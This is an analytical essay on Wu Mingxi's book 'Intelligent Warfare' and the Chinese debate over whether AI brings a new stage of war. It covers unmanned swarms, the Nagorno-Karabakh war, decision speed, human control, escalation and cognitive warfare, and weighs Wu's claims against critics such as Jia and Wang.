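# Wu Mingxi's Intelligentized Warfare: A Chinese Defence-Industry View of AI and Future War

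## Wu Mingxi, his book and its theory of a new stage of war

Wu Mingxi (吴明曦, born in 1963) is a Chinese weapons researcher and the author of 智能化战争：AI军事畅想, which the National Defense Industry Press in Beijing published in 2020. Routledge published an English edition in 2022 as *Intelligent Warfare: Prospects of Military Development in the Age of AI*. Wu argues that artificial intelligence is bringing war into a new historical stage, as engines and then computer networks did. Chinese military writers call this stage intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) and expect AI to be used throughout its weapons, command posts and influence operations. The idea matters in practice because the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's Communist Party-led armed forces, plans around an official judgement of what stage war has reached.

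### The author and the two editions

Routledge describes Wu as a research fellow with decades of work on defence technology, equipment and revolutions in military affairs, and as deputy director of the China Ordnance Society's committee on intelligent weapons and equipment. Lei Yuanshen, a former member of a State Council panel on academic degrees, adds in an endorsement that Wu took part in several military development projects. These credentials are technical, and none gives Wu a role in setting PLA doctrine. According to Puranen and Kukkola's *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (2025), which compares Chinese and Russian military writing, the PLA and the Party leadership define the stage of war themselves. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021), Bassler and Noon reported that the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of "intelligentization"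 and warned that the theorists' writings were not authoritative.

Wu's book nevertheless had institutional support from the start. Between June and August 2020, the Chinese Institute of Command and Control and the book's publisher ran a series called the "C2 Cloud Forum" (C2 stands for command and control), where Wu gave eight keynote lectures on the book. On 24 July, the PLA's official newspaper printed his article "Understanding 'Military Intelligentization'". Fei Aiguo, the institute's chairman, praised the book mainly for spreading knowledge of the subject. Zeng Yi, its honorary chairman, called it both an academic monograph and a work of popular science. Since both men represent the institute that hosted the lectures, their praise is better evidence that the book was well received than that its theory is sound.

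Zhu Qichao and Pang Chaowei translated the English edition, *Intelligent Warfare* (2022), which is 434 pages long. Some libraries date it 2023. It has 16 chapters in two parts, "Theoretical Discussions" and "Strategic and Tactical Applications", and a conclusion titled "Is There a Bright Future?" The Chinese subtitle, which Puranen and Kukkola render as "Military Imaginings of AI", suggests speculation, while the English one, "Prospects of Military Development", sounds more like a forecast.

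The contents changed as well. Routledge advertises examples that include the drone war over Nagorno-Karabakh, which Armenia and Azerbaijan fought in the autumn of 2020, and the remote killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, the best-known case of which dates from that November. Wu had finished his lectures on the Chinese book by the end of August, so at least some of the evidence in the English edition is new. Readers cannot assume that any argument it makes about Karabakh was part of what Wu told his Chinese audience in 2020.

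### The stages of war

Wu uses a scheme that Chinese military writers largely take for granted. It divides the history of war into "forms" (战争形态), each characterized by a dominant technology. War with cold weapons, such as swords and spears, gave way to war with firearms, and then to mechanized warfare with engines, armour, aircraft and massed firepower. The current form is informatized warfare (信息化战争), in which armies fight with sensors, networks and precision weapons, and the side with better information wins. *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* (Hsieh, 2020), an article in a Taiwanese air force journal, reports that the PLA sees intelligentized war as the fifth generation in this line.

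The scheme rests on a Marxist premise. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, paraphrases Friedrich Engels as saying that warfare reflects material reality, and Mao Zedong wrote in 1936 that military activity, however inventive, depends on objective material conditions. Puranen and Kukkola explain that, on this view, the form of war is a fact about the world that armies must discover and adapt to. Wu shares this emphasis on material conditions. Lei highlights Wu's treatment of science and technology as the drivers of war's evolution, though Sun Fuchun, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, notes that Wu also says military demand drives technology.

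Declaring a new stage of war would be an argument for different equipment, units and training. The PLA bases its military strategic guidelines, the basic directives for planning, on two judgements: what form war has taken and where the main threat or task will come from. The form of war then determines the "main style of operations", to which commanders adapt their campaigns and tactics. The current guidelines still describe war as informatized.

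Chinese writers treat a force's sensors, networks, command posts and weapons as one connected whole, the operation system (作战体系). In informatized war, each side tries to paralyse the other's system by striking critical nodes, such as radars and headquarters, or by disrupting the flow of information between them. Better sensors and faster links strengthen the system, but they also give its staff more data than people can read. In the Chinese theory, AI takes over that reading, suggests plans and perhaps directs part of the fighting. Puranen and Kukkola cite Wu's July 2020 article for the idea of "hybrid intelligence" (混合智能), in which commanders and machines work through an operation together.

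The kind of superiority that armies seek also changes. Mechanized armies fought for superiority in firepower and manoeuvre, and informatized armies fight for superiority in information. Chinese theorists, including Wu, propose that armies in the next stage will fight for the supremacy of intelligence (制智权), the ability to understand and decide better and faster than the enemy while disrupting the enemy's thinking. They argue that good information will still be necessary but not sufficient, because both sides may have it, and the advantage then goes to whichever uses it better.

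Few of these ideas originated with Wu. The Strategy Bridge's *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化*, an essay on the PLA's path from informatized to intelligentized war, shows that senior officers such as Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi were speaking of a coming era of intelligentization before Wu's book appeared. Pang Hongliang published a book with the same main title, 智能化战争, in 2018, and the government had already pointed towards intelligentization in its defence white papers. Wu's own contribution is to try to turn this widely shared expectation into a system, with a list of changes, a set of applications and a way to measure progress.

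### The framework

Wang Zherong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, summarises Wu's system as ten transformations in the nature of war, eight applications and evaluation criteria in nine dimensions. The chapter on the transformation of war is the longest in the theoretical half, at 46 pages, and follows two shorter ones on global conditions and trends in warfare. Wang's list of the book's main topics includes the strategic causes of war, the foundations on which states wage it, new operational capabilities, deterrence and the control of war once it has begun. Wu is therefore claiming that AI would change the political use of force, through deterrence and the control of escalation, as well as the weapons and the conduct of war.

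After the transformations, Wu discusses the technology and then what he calls an AI-based "ecology". The word suggests that he wants readers to look beyond individual weapons to the surroundings that make them useful. This fits the wider Chinese discussion. Puranen and Kukkola find that Chinese authors trace the military change to a change in society as a whole, where AI, big-data analysis and industrial robots are spreading together. On this view, an army that wants to intelligentize needs data, communications and computing as well as new weapons, and each has little value without the others.

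The next step is preparation through "parallel" training, in which simulated forces run beside real ones so that an army can fight on a computer the battles it cannot stage on a range. The method suits AI in particular, because learning systems need many examples and a country at peace produces hardly any real battles. But a system that learns from a simulation also learns whatever the simulation's designers got wrong about the enemy. The PLA, which has not fought a major war since 1979, has fewer ways than some rivals to catch such errors.

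The theoretical half ends with a short chapter on the evolution of the "OSoS", apparently the translators' abbreviation for an operational system of systems. The eight applications match the first eight chapters of the second part, which cover unmanned operations, cyberspace, hypersonic weapons, joint operations across all domains, cognitive confrontation, military operations around the world, urban fighting and the "gray zone", where states apply pressure short of open war. Hypersonic missiles are a type of weapon, cities are a place to fight and the gray zone is a level of hostility, and states faced all of these before AI had much to do with them. Wu's claim has to be that AI changes each one, which is harder to show than that it changes the control of drones, for example.

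The nine-dimensional criteria fit most naturally in the final chapter, "Intelligent Construction and Evaluation". "Construction" is the usual Chinese term for building up forces, and "military intelligence" in this book means the military use of AI, not spying. Such criteria matter to the theory because armies are expected to become intelligentized gradually, so there has to be a way to judge when one has reached the new stage.

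### Jia and Wang's objection

The most developed Chinese case against a new stage of war is Jia and Wang (2020), *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The influence of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), published in the same year as Wu's book. Jia Zifang, who taught at China Foreign Affairs University, and Wang Dong, who taught at Peking University, accept that AI makes armies more capable and that war is becoming more automated, but they deny that this amounts to a change of generation. Many people hold the view they dispute, including the American analyst Paul Scharre. Zhu Qichao, later Wu's translator, had translated Scharre's book on autonomous weapons into Chinese with colleagues in 2019.

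Jia and Wang define a form of war by how an army generates fighting power through its people, weapons and organisation and the relations among them. They then ask how AI affects the individual unit, the structure that connects units and the course of a fight.

AI improves the unit's perception and cuts its cost. In a US Navy exercise in October 2017, sonar buoys sent their signals to an MQ-9 drone, which relayed them to a ground station. An algorithm there worked out a search plan and sent it back to the drone, which could monitor a submarine over a wider area than a crewed aircraft could. The larger saving is in time. The American F-22 fighter took about 15 years to go from a prototype's first flight to initial service, and training each pilot takes about five years and costs between 3 and 11 million dollars. A trained AI system can be copied into the next aircraft, so a force that loses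 machines in a short war has some hope of replacing them.

The effect on structure follows from the low cost. Armies of earlier ages had the shape of a tree, with orders passing down from a headquarters. Informatized forces form a network, which is faster but depends on a few critical nodes: an aircraft carrier or an early-warning aircraft is worth far more than a single fighter, and its loss can cripple the rest. A swarm of cheap unmanned vehicles that coordinate with one another has no such centre, and the survivors can regroup when some of them go down. Numbers help as well. By Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, a force's strength grows with the square of its size:

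strength ∝ effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

Twice as many drones of equal quality thus have four times the fighting strength. Jia and Wang overstate this growth by calling it exponential when the law is quadratic, but the advantage is still large. In combat, AI speeds up the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the slower side may lose control of events.

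Jia and Wang conclude that AI is an "enabler" (赋能器) of the existing system, even though all this might seem to support Wu. AI works through the sensors, links and weapons of informatized war, and it mainly affects battles and campaigns. Even with swarms, a great power still depends on headquarters, airfields and radar stations. Jia and Wang classify AI as a subset of information technology, whereas earlier stages of war rested on whole families of invention such as gunpowder, machines and computers. They propose the name "informatized war based on intelligent units", and they call it inaccurate to treat the arrival of AI as a change on the scale of the shift from mechanized to informatized war.

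Puranen and Kukkola also complain that writers on intelligentized war too often argue from a few spectacular cases. They cite a 2016 newspaper article that inferred a revolution in military command from AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go. The complaint is relevant to Wu's book, which Routledge advertises partly for its "vivid examples". The tracking of Osama bin Laden was a triumph of intelligence-gathering, and the American strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020 used a remotely piloted drone and precision missiles. Both are nearly perfect examples of informatized war. Karabakh is a better case for Wu, but Puranen and Kukkola place it among the limited wars that prompt partial changes in military thinking, a much smaller change than the one that followed the Gulf War of 1991.

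The objection also has weaknesses. Jia and Wang treat AI as a tool for tasks with clear boundaries and explicit rules, such as board games and image recognition, and say such systems cannot develop directly into general AI. That was a fair description of most systems in 2020, but today's general-purpose models plan and carry out open-ended work, so an argument based on AI's narrowness has lost much of its force. Calling AI a subset of information technology doesn't settle much either, since Jia and Wang place the guided missile in a later age than the tank even though both are machines. Their own definition of a form of war may even favour Wu in the long run. It requires a change in the relations among people, weapons and organisation, and those relations have changed if an army can copy its skill instead of training it and machines make decisions that officers used to make.

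The answer affects strategy as well as terminology. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, another of Wu's endorsers, imagines "intelligent" deterrence replacing nuclear deterrence, which would give a state reason to rethink its whole strategy. Jia and Wang think AI leaves the nuclear balance unchanged. They argue that it strengthens conventional deterrence between China and the United States, because each side becomes better able to destroy the other's critical nodes and so has more reason to avoid a war. On their view, a state has reason to improve the forces it already has.

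On present evidence, Jia and Wang describe existing armies better than Wu does, though Wu may yet prove right about the direction of change. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, finds a similarly conditional view in the PLA's own debate, that the change could prove revolutionary depending on how far AI develops. Official Chinese sources place the world in only the earliest phase of intelligentization and give no date for its full arrival. Two Chinese academics, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, predicted in 2021 that AI would handle routine tasks until about 2030, small swarms would fight increasingly outside human control around the 2050s, and general AI would command whole formations at some unspecified later date. AI has since advanced fast enough to make the later dates look slow, at least for the software. But Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's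 New Revolution in Military Affairs*, judges that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces, so outsiders lack the data to apply Wu's nine criteria to the army they were written for.

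## Unmanned forces, machine-speed decisions and human control

Unmanned operations come first among Wu's eight applications. According to Routledge's description of *Intelligent Warfare*, Wu envisions a future in which opposing sides fight through virtual and unmanned systems, which "may help avoid the brutality and high death toll" of traditional war. But machines could take over much of the fighting and still leave wars as bloody as before.

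### The case for unmanned forces

Many Chinese military writers share the military prediction. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, surveyed articles by Chinese writers and found the PLA thinking about a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomous systems. Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng (2026) give a detailed recent version of the argument in 关注无人精确毁伤作战 ("Focus on unmanned precision-destruction operations"), which the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published in October. They say that unmanned forces are moving from a supporting to a key role in breaking up an enemy's operational system.

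To keep drones cheap, Wang Jun and Yan want designers to use mature commercial technology, limit each drone to scouting, jamming or striking, and build it from modules and 3D-printed parts. Commanders hesitate to send crewed aircraft into the best-defended airspace because they may lose the pilots too. Wang Jun and Yan would send cheap drones there and accept the losses.

Suppose a defender fires one interceptor at each of ten drones and stops nine, and each interceptor costs as much as twenty drones. The defender has spent the price of 200 drones to destroy nine. The cost would be very different if the defender could use guns or jammers. An essay on unmanned and counter-unmanned operations in *PLA Daily* (July 2021) says the defence has the wider range of tools, from traditional air defences to specialised counter-drone systems.

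Having many sensors and weapons also makes an attack harder to interrupt. In a traditional "kill chain", one unit finds the target, another decides, another fires and another checks the damage, and the loss of any link stops the attack. Wang Jun and Yan want a "kill web", in which many sensors can pass targets to many weapons. If each of four links has a 90 per cent chance of working under attack, the chain works about 66 per cent of the time. If every link has an equally good backup, the figure rises to 96 per cent. This assumes that links and their backups fail independently, but a jammer that blocks one radio may well block its backup.

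The case for unmanned forces is weakest on endurance. Machines don't tire, and Wang Jun and Yan imagine them hidden at sea in advance or holding position in the air. But a small battery-powered drone typically flies for less than an hour, and aircraft that can circle for a day cost millions of dollars, so machines cheap enough to lose usually can't wait for long.

Large numbers also create a need for autonomy, because no army has enough operators to steer thousands of drones one by one. Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu (2021), in the *PLA Daily* article 警惕智能化作战新挑战 ("Guard against the new challenges of intelligentized operations"), sort intelligent weapons into three grades:

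- A "rule-based" weapon carries out its task under fixed rules, such as attacking any radar that transmits on certain frequencies.
- An "adaptive" weapon receives an intention, such as suppressing the air defences in a valley, and works out how to achieve it.
- A "deliberative" weapon receives the concept of an operation and adjusts its own part as the fighting develops.

The examples are only illustrative, but the grades show how the human role changes. People specify a rule, then an aim, then only a general idea, and at each grade they have to do so further ahead of the attack. Wang Jun and Yan favour this shift. They want swarms whose members react to their neighbours, divide targets among themselves and depend less on orders from the rear.

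Chinese industry is already promoting the idea. Defense One (2025) reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco showed an "AI-Enabled Synthetic Brigade" at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, combining armoured vehicles, swarming drones, loitering munitions and electronic warfare. An airshow display is weak evidence of what a brigade can do in the field. In October 2026, Wang Jun and Yan were still calling for common data links and communication protocols to remove the barriers between unmanned forces on land, at sea and in the air. This suggests that the PLA has not yet solved the fairly basic problem of connecting these forces.

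### What happened in Nagorno-Karabakh

The 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, one of the examples Routledge advertises, is the best available test of Wu's prediction. Azerbaijan used scout, armed and "suicide" drones against Armenia's air defences and ground troops, as the *PLA Daily* essay of July 2021 recounts. Armenia fought back with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles.

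Azerbaijan used different types of drone together to attack Armenian air defences. It converted old An-2 biplanes into unmanned decoys and flew them towards Armenian positions. Air-defence crews that switched on their radars or fired revealed their locations. Azerbaijan could then strike them with an armed drone such as the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, or with a Harop, an Israeli loitering munition that circles over an area before diving onto its target. With the air defences weakened, drones could hunt tanks, artillery and trucks more freely.

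This supports much of the argument about cost. The decoys were obsolete aircraft that Azerbaijan could spare, and they did a job no commander would give to a pilot. The armed drones found and struck targets in places where a crewed aircraft would have been at serious risk.

The war provides much less evidence about autonomy, because drones replaced aircrews but people still made the decisions. A crew in a ground station flew each TB2, watched its camera feed and released its weapons. An operator could choose the Harop's target over a video link. The Harop can also home in on radar signals by itself, which makes it the closest thing in that war to an autonomous weapon, but it is still rule-based in the terms that Li and his colleagues use. Drones that share an operator's picture are not a swarm, either.

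Azerbaijan still needed infantry to finish the war. Its soldiers, many of them lightly armed and on foot, took the hilltop town of Shusha in early November, and Armenia accepted a ceasefire within days. Wu could reasonably reply that 2020 was early and that software has improved enormously since. In that case, Karabakh is evidence for cheap unmanned aircraft, but the case for autonomous ones needs other evidence.

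### The shrinking decision cycle

Speed is the usual candidate. Li and his colleagues give a series of times for the OODA loop, which belongs to them and not to Wu:

| War | Time for one cycle | Change from the previous war |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | about 3 days | – |
| Kosovo, 1999 | about 3 hours | 24 times faster |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes | about 9 times faster |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes | about 2 times faster |
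| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | nearly simultaneous | not measurable |

Wu concludes that war is entering an age of "instant kills", in which chances to gain an advantage pass almost as soon as they appear and a commander who relies on experience alone seems slow.

The figures deserve some suspicion because Li and his colleagues don't define what they are timing or give a source. Three days is roughly how long American staffs in the Gulf needed to plan a day's air missions, while the Karabakh entry describes a single drone that carries both the camera and the missile. The figures therefore seem to compare the time needed to plan many missions with the time one drone needs to carry out a strike.

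Even at face value, the series fits poorly with a theory about AI, because the cycle became 432 times faster between 1991 and 2003, before modern machine learning had reached the battlefield. That speedup came from better sensors, data links, precision weapons and armed drones, which all belong to informatized warfare. Jia and Wang, who regard AI as an improvement to the existing form of war, could cite this table as easily as Wu could.

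A faster cycle doesn't guarantee a better result, either. On the same newspaper page, Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao note that Yugoslav forces in the Kosovo war hid their equipment in mountains and forests and kept more than 80 per cent of their fighting strength through 78 days of NATO bombing. NATO's cycle was supposedly 24 times faster than the one in the Gulf War, but NATO could still strike only the targets it had found.

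The better argument for AI is that faster sensors and weapons don't shorten the time officers spend thinking. Suppose officers spend four minutes of a ten-minute cycle thinking. Halving everything else brings the total down to seven minutes, and even instantaneous sensors and weapons can't bring it below four. Once its machinery is fast, an army that wants to go faster has to give its officers less time to think or take some decisions away from them, and it has more reason to do so if it believes its enemy already has.

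### Officers and machines

Wu's answer to this problem is the "hybrid intelligence" of commanders and machines. Fei Aiguo, in endorsing Wu's book, said he found its discussion of the relation between AI and command particularly valuable. But the term "hybrid intelligence" doesn't specify how much the machine decides. Iida reports an assumption in the PLA's debate that shared decision-making will become normal, with AI taking command and making decisions to complement human officers. That would make AI more than an adviser, though how far Chinese writers want machines to replace commanders is disputed.

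Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng (2026) give a more concrete account in 理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革 ("Understanding the change in ways of thinking in intelligentized war"), which *PLA Daily* published in November. They describe a division of labor in which machines handle quantity and people judge quality. Algorithms combine data from many sensors in seconds or less, discard what seems redundant and draw up possible plans, each with an estimate of its chances and costs. The commander then weighs the strategy and the values at stake and picks a plan.

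The situation changes too quickly for Zhang and Meng to expect that plan to be the best possible, so they advise commanders to settle for a good one that can adapt. They also want commanders to think in probabilities. If the system gives a 60 per cent chance of an attack from the north and 40 per cent from the south, a commander who plans only for the likelier attack may leave the south undefended, while one who follows the probabilities will keep some forces there. The machine's output may contradict the commander's first instinct or include a plan that nobody had considered, and Zhang and Meng regard this as one of its main benefits.

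This is a sensible use of a computer, but qualitative judgement is hard to separate from quantitative calculation, because deciding which reports are noise already requires judgement. If the software discards a doubtful report that civilians are sheltering in a building, the officer who compares the plans will never know there was a question of values to weigh. A plan's estimated losses likewise depend on what somebody told the system to count. An officer with ten seconds to choose among ranked options has formal authority but very little real control over the decision.

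Some Chinese writers have been warier of handing the process over to machines. In *PLA Daily* in May 2020, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang complained that war games had become less useful as computers came to run them and left people little room to intervene. They proposed that computers calculate routine matters such as movement and fuel, while people handle command decisions and damage. Wang Jun and Yan describe a kind of operation in which an integrated intelligent command system supports the whole sequence from locating the target to assessing the damage.

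Resilience also makes control harder. Zhang and Meng want soldiers, drones and headquarters to share information, so that the force can keep observing and deciding after an enemy destroys a command post. Wang Jun and Yan want swarms to regroup and fight on when their links fail. Both abilities have clear military value, but a swarm that can fight without its headquarters may keep fighting after the headquarters has agreed to a ceasefire. The better it can fight without communications, the more its makers need to decide beforehand when it must stop.

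### Escalation and deterrence

Wu's main topics include deterrence and the control of war, but neither the publisher's description of the book nor its endorsements mention a specific safeguard, such as a ban on certain weapons or a rule about which decisions people must make.

In May 2020, the month before Wu began his lectures, *PLA Daily* published an article listing the dangers, 管控好智能化风险 ("Managing the risks of intelligentization well"). In it, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020) describe an arms race that is a prisoner's dilemma. Every major power would be safer if all of them waited for reliable systems, but none wants to wait while its rivals go ahead, so they all field systems they don't fully trust. These systems become less reliable in war, because enemies feed them false data and AI systems operating in the same place can interfere with one another in ways their designers never tested.

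Xu and Yang worry most about the pressure to strike first. They imagine a fully automated battlefield on which AI quickly locates targets such as missile silos and aircraft carriers and plans precise attacks on them. A government that expects to have only minutes to respond may decide that waiting to be attacked is too dangerous. Unmanned scouts add to the pressure because a nervous defender may assume that an underwater drone near a naval base has come to attack, even if it is only there to observe.

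A year later, Li and his colleagues warned that machine-learning systems are "black boxes" whose behaviour people can't fully predict, and that the risk rises with the machine's autonomy. They write that if much of a war takes place between unmanned systems, the potential danger is incalculable and hard to control. Routledge presents nearly the same kind of war as the hopeful part of Wu's vision.

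Wang Feiyue is far more optimistic. He suggests that "intelligent" deterrence may replace nuclear deterrence, and he describes the book's mission as turning intelligent wars into "peaceful conflicts". These are Wang Feiyue's words and shouldn't be read as Wu's doctrine. He also doesn't explain here how AI would deter an enemy that can't see the threat or doesn't believe it. Nuclear weapons deter because each side knows roughly what the other has and what it would do. An advantage in AI is mostly software, which is hard to count and may not last, and a state that demonstrates it gives its enemy a chance to study it.

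Huang Zhong (2020), in 智能武器 ("Intelligent weapons"), expects nearly the opposite of Wang Feiyue. He argues that a state with the lead in AI will be more willing to use strategic nuclear weapons, or threaten to, to gain an overall advantage, while a state facing defeat in an intelligent war will be tempted to use tactical ones to regain the initiative. He expects nuclear arms races to intensify and crises to become harder to manage.

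Jia and Wang lie between the two, since they think that AI leaves nuclear stability intact. Their view assumes that both sides keep nuclear forces that can survive a first strike. The scenario that Xu and Yang describe would undermine that assumption if AI became good enough at finding missile launchers and submarines. So the dispute depends largely on the technical question of whether AI helps the side searching for these forces more than the side hiding them. A state that doesn't know the answer can still become frightened if it suspects that its rival does.

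### Would machine war spare lives?

In the book's concluding chapter, Wu asks whether there is a bright future. The most attractive part of his vision is the humanitarian claim that a war in which drones destroy drones should kill fewer people than one in which soldiers kill soldiers.

The 44-day Karabakh war doesn't support Wu's hope that machines will fight machines instead of people. More than 6,000 soldiers died, though both armies were small. Azerbaijan's drones spared the pilots who would otherwise have flown the missions, but their targets were mostly vehicles, guns and positions with people in them. Wars of machines against soldiers will probably be common for a long time, because few countries can replace their soldiers with machines as fast as their enemies can.

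Li Jiyong, who wrote about the future of the infantry on the same *PLA Daily* page as Xu and Yang, doubted that people would ever leave the battlefield. He argued that however unmanned and intelligent war becomes, the clash of systems ends in people fighting people, and the infantry will still face bloodshed while planners pursue "zero casualties". The battle for Shusha fits his description well, and a fight for any large city, where residents would also be in danger, probably would too.

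Lower losses could also make wars more frequent, because a leader who expects none of their own soldiers to die has lost one of the stronger reasons to hesitate. Xu and Yang warn that cheap swarms and low casualties change what a state stands to lose and gain from war, and greatly lower the threshold for starting one. Nobody knows the real figures, but if machines halved the deaths in a typical war and made wars three times as common, total deaths would rise by half.

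Armies usually stop fighting when they can't bear further losses, but Wang Jun and Yan want unmanned forces because their losses are easy to bear. In a war that began between machines, a state that could keep replacing its drones would have little reason to surrender when it lost them. To end the war, its enemy would have to threaten something that mattered more. Wang Jun and Yan already include "war potential" among the targets, alongside command centres and air defences. This can mean factories, power stations and railways, where civilians work and which they depend on.

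## Attacking minds and decisions

An army can also try to end a war by influencing the people who decide whether to continue it. Wu covers this in "Cognitive Confrontation", a separate chapter of *Intelligent Warfare* from those on cyberspace and the gray zone, although hacking and peacetime propaganda are obvious ways to do it. Chinese writers treat the perceptions, judgement and will of leaders, soldiers and the public as a field of battle, which they call the cognitive domain.

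T.wai (2026), a research institute in Turin, notes that writers conventionally trace the ambition to attack an enemy's mind to Sun Tzu's ideal of winning without fighting. It explains the renewed interest by noting that sensors and data links affect a war only when somebody turns their output into a decision, so attacking that person's mind looks like the most direct route to an advantage.

### Deceiving commanders and persuading populations

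Disrupting a commander's understanding of the battle is very different from shifting a population's opinion. It involves a handful of people, may take only minutes and needs to work only once. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025), a review of writing on the subject, describes two Chinese researchers who use "cognitive confrontation" (认知对抗) to mean attacks on the enemy's understanding of the battlespace. Another Chinese writer, Yang Cunshe, wants to use interference, confusion and blocking to add to the fog of war, so that the enemy is more likely to make wrong decisions.

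Confusion can help the attacker even when nobody believes the lie. Suppose a commander thinks attacks from the north and the south are equally likely. Scouts then report tanks in the north, which they would do before 80 per cent of northern attacks and 20 per cent of southern ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a northern attack rises to 80 per cent:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8

Now suppose the enemy can fake such reports, so that they appear before 60 per cent of southern attacks. The same report should then raise the estimate only to 57 per cent:

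0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.57

A commander who doesn't know about the fakes will be too confident and may strip the south of troops, while one who does know learns almost nothing from the scouts. AI makes convincing fakes easier to make, and if a headquarters uses software to read its reports, the enemy can try to fool the software as well as the people.

Persuading a population takes much longer, and it affects a war only if public opinion eventually influences the government or the army. Here AI helps mainly by producing text, images and sound cheaply. In a 2025 article, Jia and Wang, who had denied in 2020 that AI was bringing a new stage of war, call generative AI a disruptive technology. They argue that it lets many kinds of international actor produce persuasive material quickly and in bulk. A program can also revise its messages faster than human writers could. It might post a thousand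 versions of a rumour in the morning, measure which ones spread and rewrite the others by the afternoon.

Jia and Wang also expect lasting "information pollution", deeper divisions between states and a higher risk of conflict. They now describe a move towards "intelligentized cognitive warfare". This brings their vocabulary closer to Wu's, but propaganda can change without the whole form of war changing.

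### The war between social media groups

Routledge lists "the war between social media groups" among the examples in Wu's book, without naming the groups or their dispute. A crisis over Taiwan shows how such a conflict might run. In *New Tech, New Concepts*, Takagi (2022), a colonel in Japan's army, predicts that China's main message would be that the crisis is a domestic matter other countries should leave alone, while the United States and its allies would speak of defending a democratic society. Many smaller stories would support each message.

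One network of accounts might therefore tell Americans that a distant war will raise prices and kill their children. A rival network might post videos of Taiwanese families in shelters. Both can use AI to write the way people in a particular town do, answer comments at any hour and replace accounts that a platform removes.

Volume alone gives only a temporary advantage, because readers have limited time. If two rival networks each publish 1,000 posts a day, each accounts for half of the posts. A network that moves to 9,000 has 90 per cent, but it falls back to half as soon as its rival does the same. The result then depends on which stories people find believable, and on the platform's owner, whose software chooses what they see. China also has a defensive advantage that owes little to AI, because it blocks the largest Western platforms at home, which makes its public harder to reach.

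When Wu published in 2020, people and fairly simple scripts ran most such campaigns. The example was then one of informatized war, like the killing of Soleimani. It suits his argument better today because one program can hold thousands of conversations at once.

### Supremacy of intelligence

The older aim in Chinese theory is information supremacy (制信息权), which means knowing more than the enemy. Puranen and Kukkola find that American and Russian officers also accept its importance. Supremacy of intelligence (制智权) depends instead on out-thinking the enemy and disrupting its thinking, which an army can do without having better information.

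Suppose two navies watching the same strait have equally good information, and both see sixty ships leave three ports. One staff works out in ten minutes that forty are decoys, while the other needs two hours. The first staff has the supremacy of intelligence until the second catches up, and it can delay that by feeding the second false radar signals.

Wu is among the theorists who propose this aim, but he didn't invent the term. Major General He Fuchu used it in 2017, according to Small Wars Journal, and Dong Jianmin put it in the title of a February 2019 article in *China National Defense Daily*. Iida reports that Dong argued commanders need machines to keep up with the battle. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's infantry college had made a similar case in 2018 for what they called "intelligence superiority" (智能优势).

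Both arguments are mainly about improving one's own decisions. He Fuchu listed the supremacy of intelligence separately from "mental/cognitive dominance" (制脑权), literally control of the brain. The two ideas often appear together, but an army could gain supremacy of intelligence by thinking faster, without attacking the enemy's mind.

Some Chinese work aims to improve soldiers' brains directly. An article in the Party's leading theoretical journal proposed training soldiers with electromagnetic stimulation and with neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their brain activity and learn to change it. Brain-computer interfaces are also among the listed subjects of Wu's book.

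### Control of the enemy's will

According to Takagi, Chinese thinkers have clearly stated that the core of intelligentized warfare is directly controlling the will of the enemy's presidents, legislators, commanders and ordinary citizens. He thinks American analysts have largely missed this because they treat AI as a better tool for a familiar kind of war.

His explanation starts with the difficulty of invading Taiwan. Strong currents and a shallow seabed make the strait difficult for submarines, and landing craft are vulnerable to anti-ship missiles. A surprise attack on American forces might delay American help to Taiwan, but it could also enrage the American public and start a long war. A method that made Taiwan and its allies give in without a conventional war would therefore appeal to Chinese leaders.

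Takagi's main example is a tiny robot, perhaps disguised as a small animal, that sneaks into a leader's room and threatens the leader or their family. It could use drugs or lethal force, or project its demands as text, sound and images. Citizens might turn against a country that did this, so the attacker would use false news to prepare them to accept the leader's change of policy.

The leader in the story understands the situation perfectly well and gives in out of fear, not because of deception or persuasion. AI may help the robot enter the room, but the pressure comes from a death threat, which is a very old method. A government could remove a threatened leader from the chain of command, so control over one person's will may not last long.

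The robot comes from Pang Hongliang's book, which Takagi read in Japanese translation and also cites for his central claim. He never cites Wu. His article is therefore evidence about Pang's theory, not Wu's, though a reader could easily confuse the two because the books have the same Chinese main title.

Takagi acknowledges that Pang's methods aren't an official plan, but says that Xi Jinping officially adopted Pang's theory in 2019. The claim about Xi goes too far, because that year's defence white paper said only that intelligentized warfare was on the horizon. Naganuma (2025), in a comparison of PLA writing with Western research, finds no reference in the white paper to cognitive domain operations, the PLA's usual name for such attacks, so the white paper can hardly have adopted the part of the theory that Takagi considers its core.

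Naganuma's account of these operations is more modest. The PLA would select, shape and pass on information in peace and war to influence judgements and win people over. It would hope to make an enemy yield without fighting, or to secure victory after a little fighting. Chinese writers stress how these operations contribute to military victory, which suggests that most of them still expect to need military force.

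A 2026 article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, shows that the subject now interests senior officers. Zhu wrote in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, that cognitive warfare, in contrast to the traditional physical sphere, will be the basis of advanced combat capabilities. According to Dmytro Sizov (2026), who reported on the article for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Zhu wants the PLA to use AI to get ahead of its enemy in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare.

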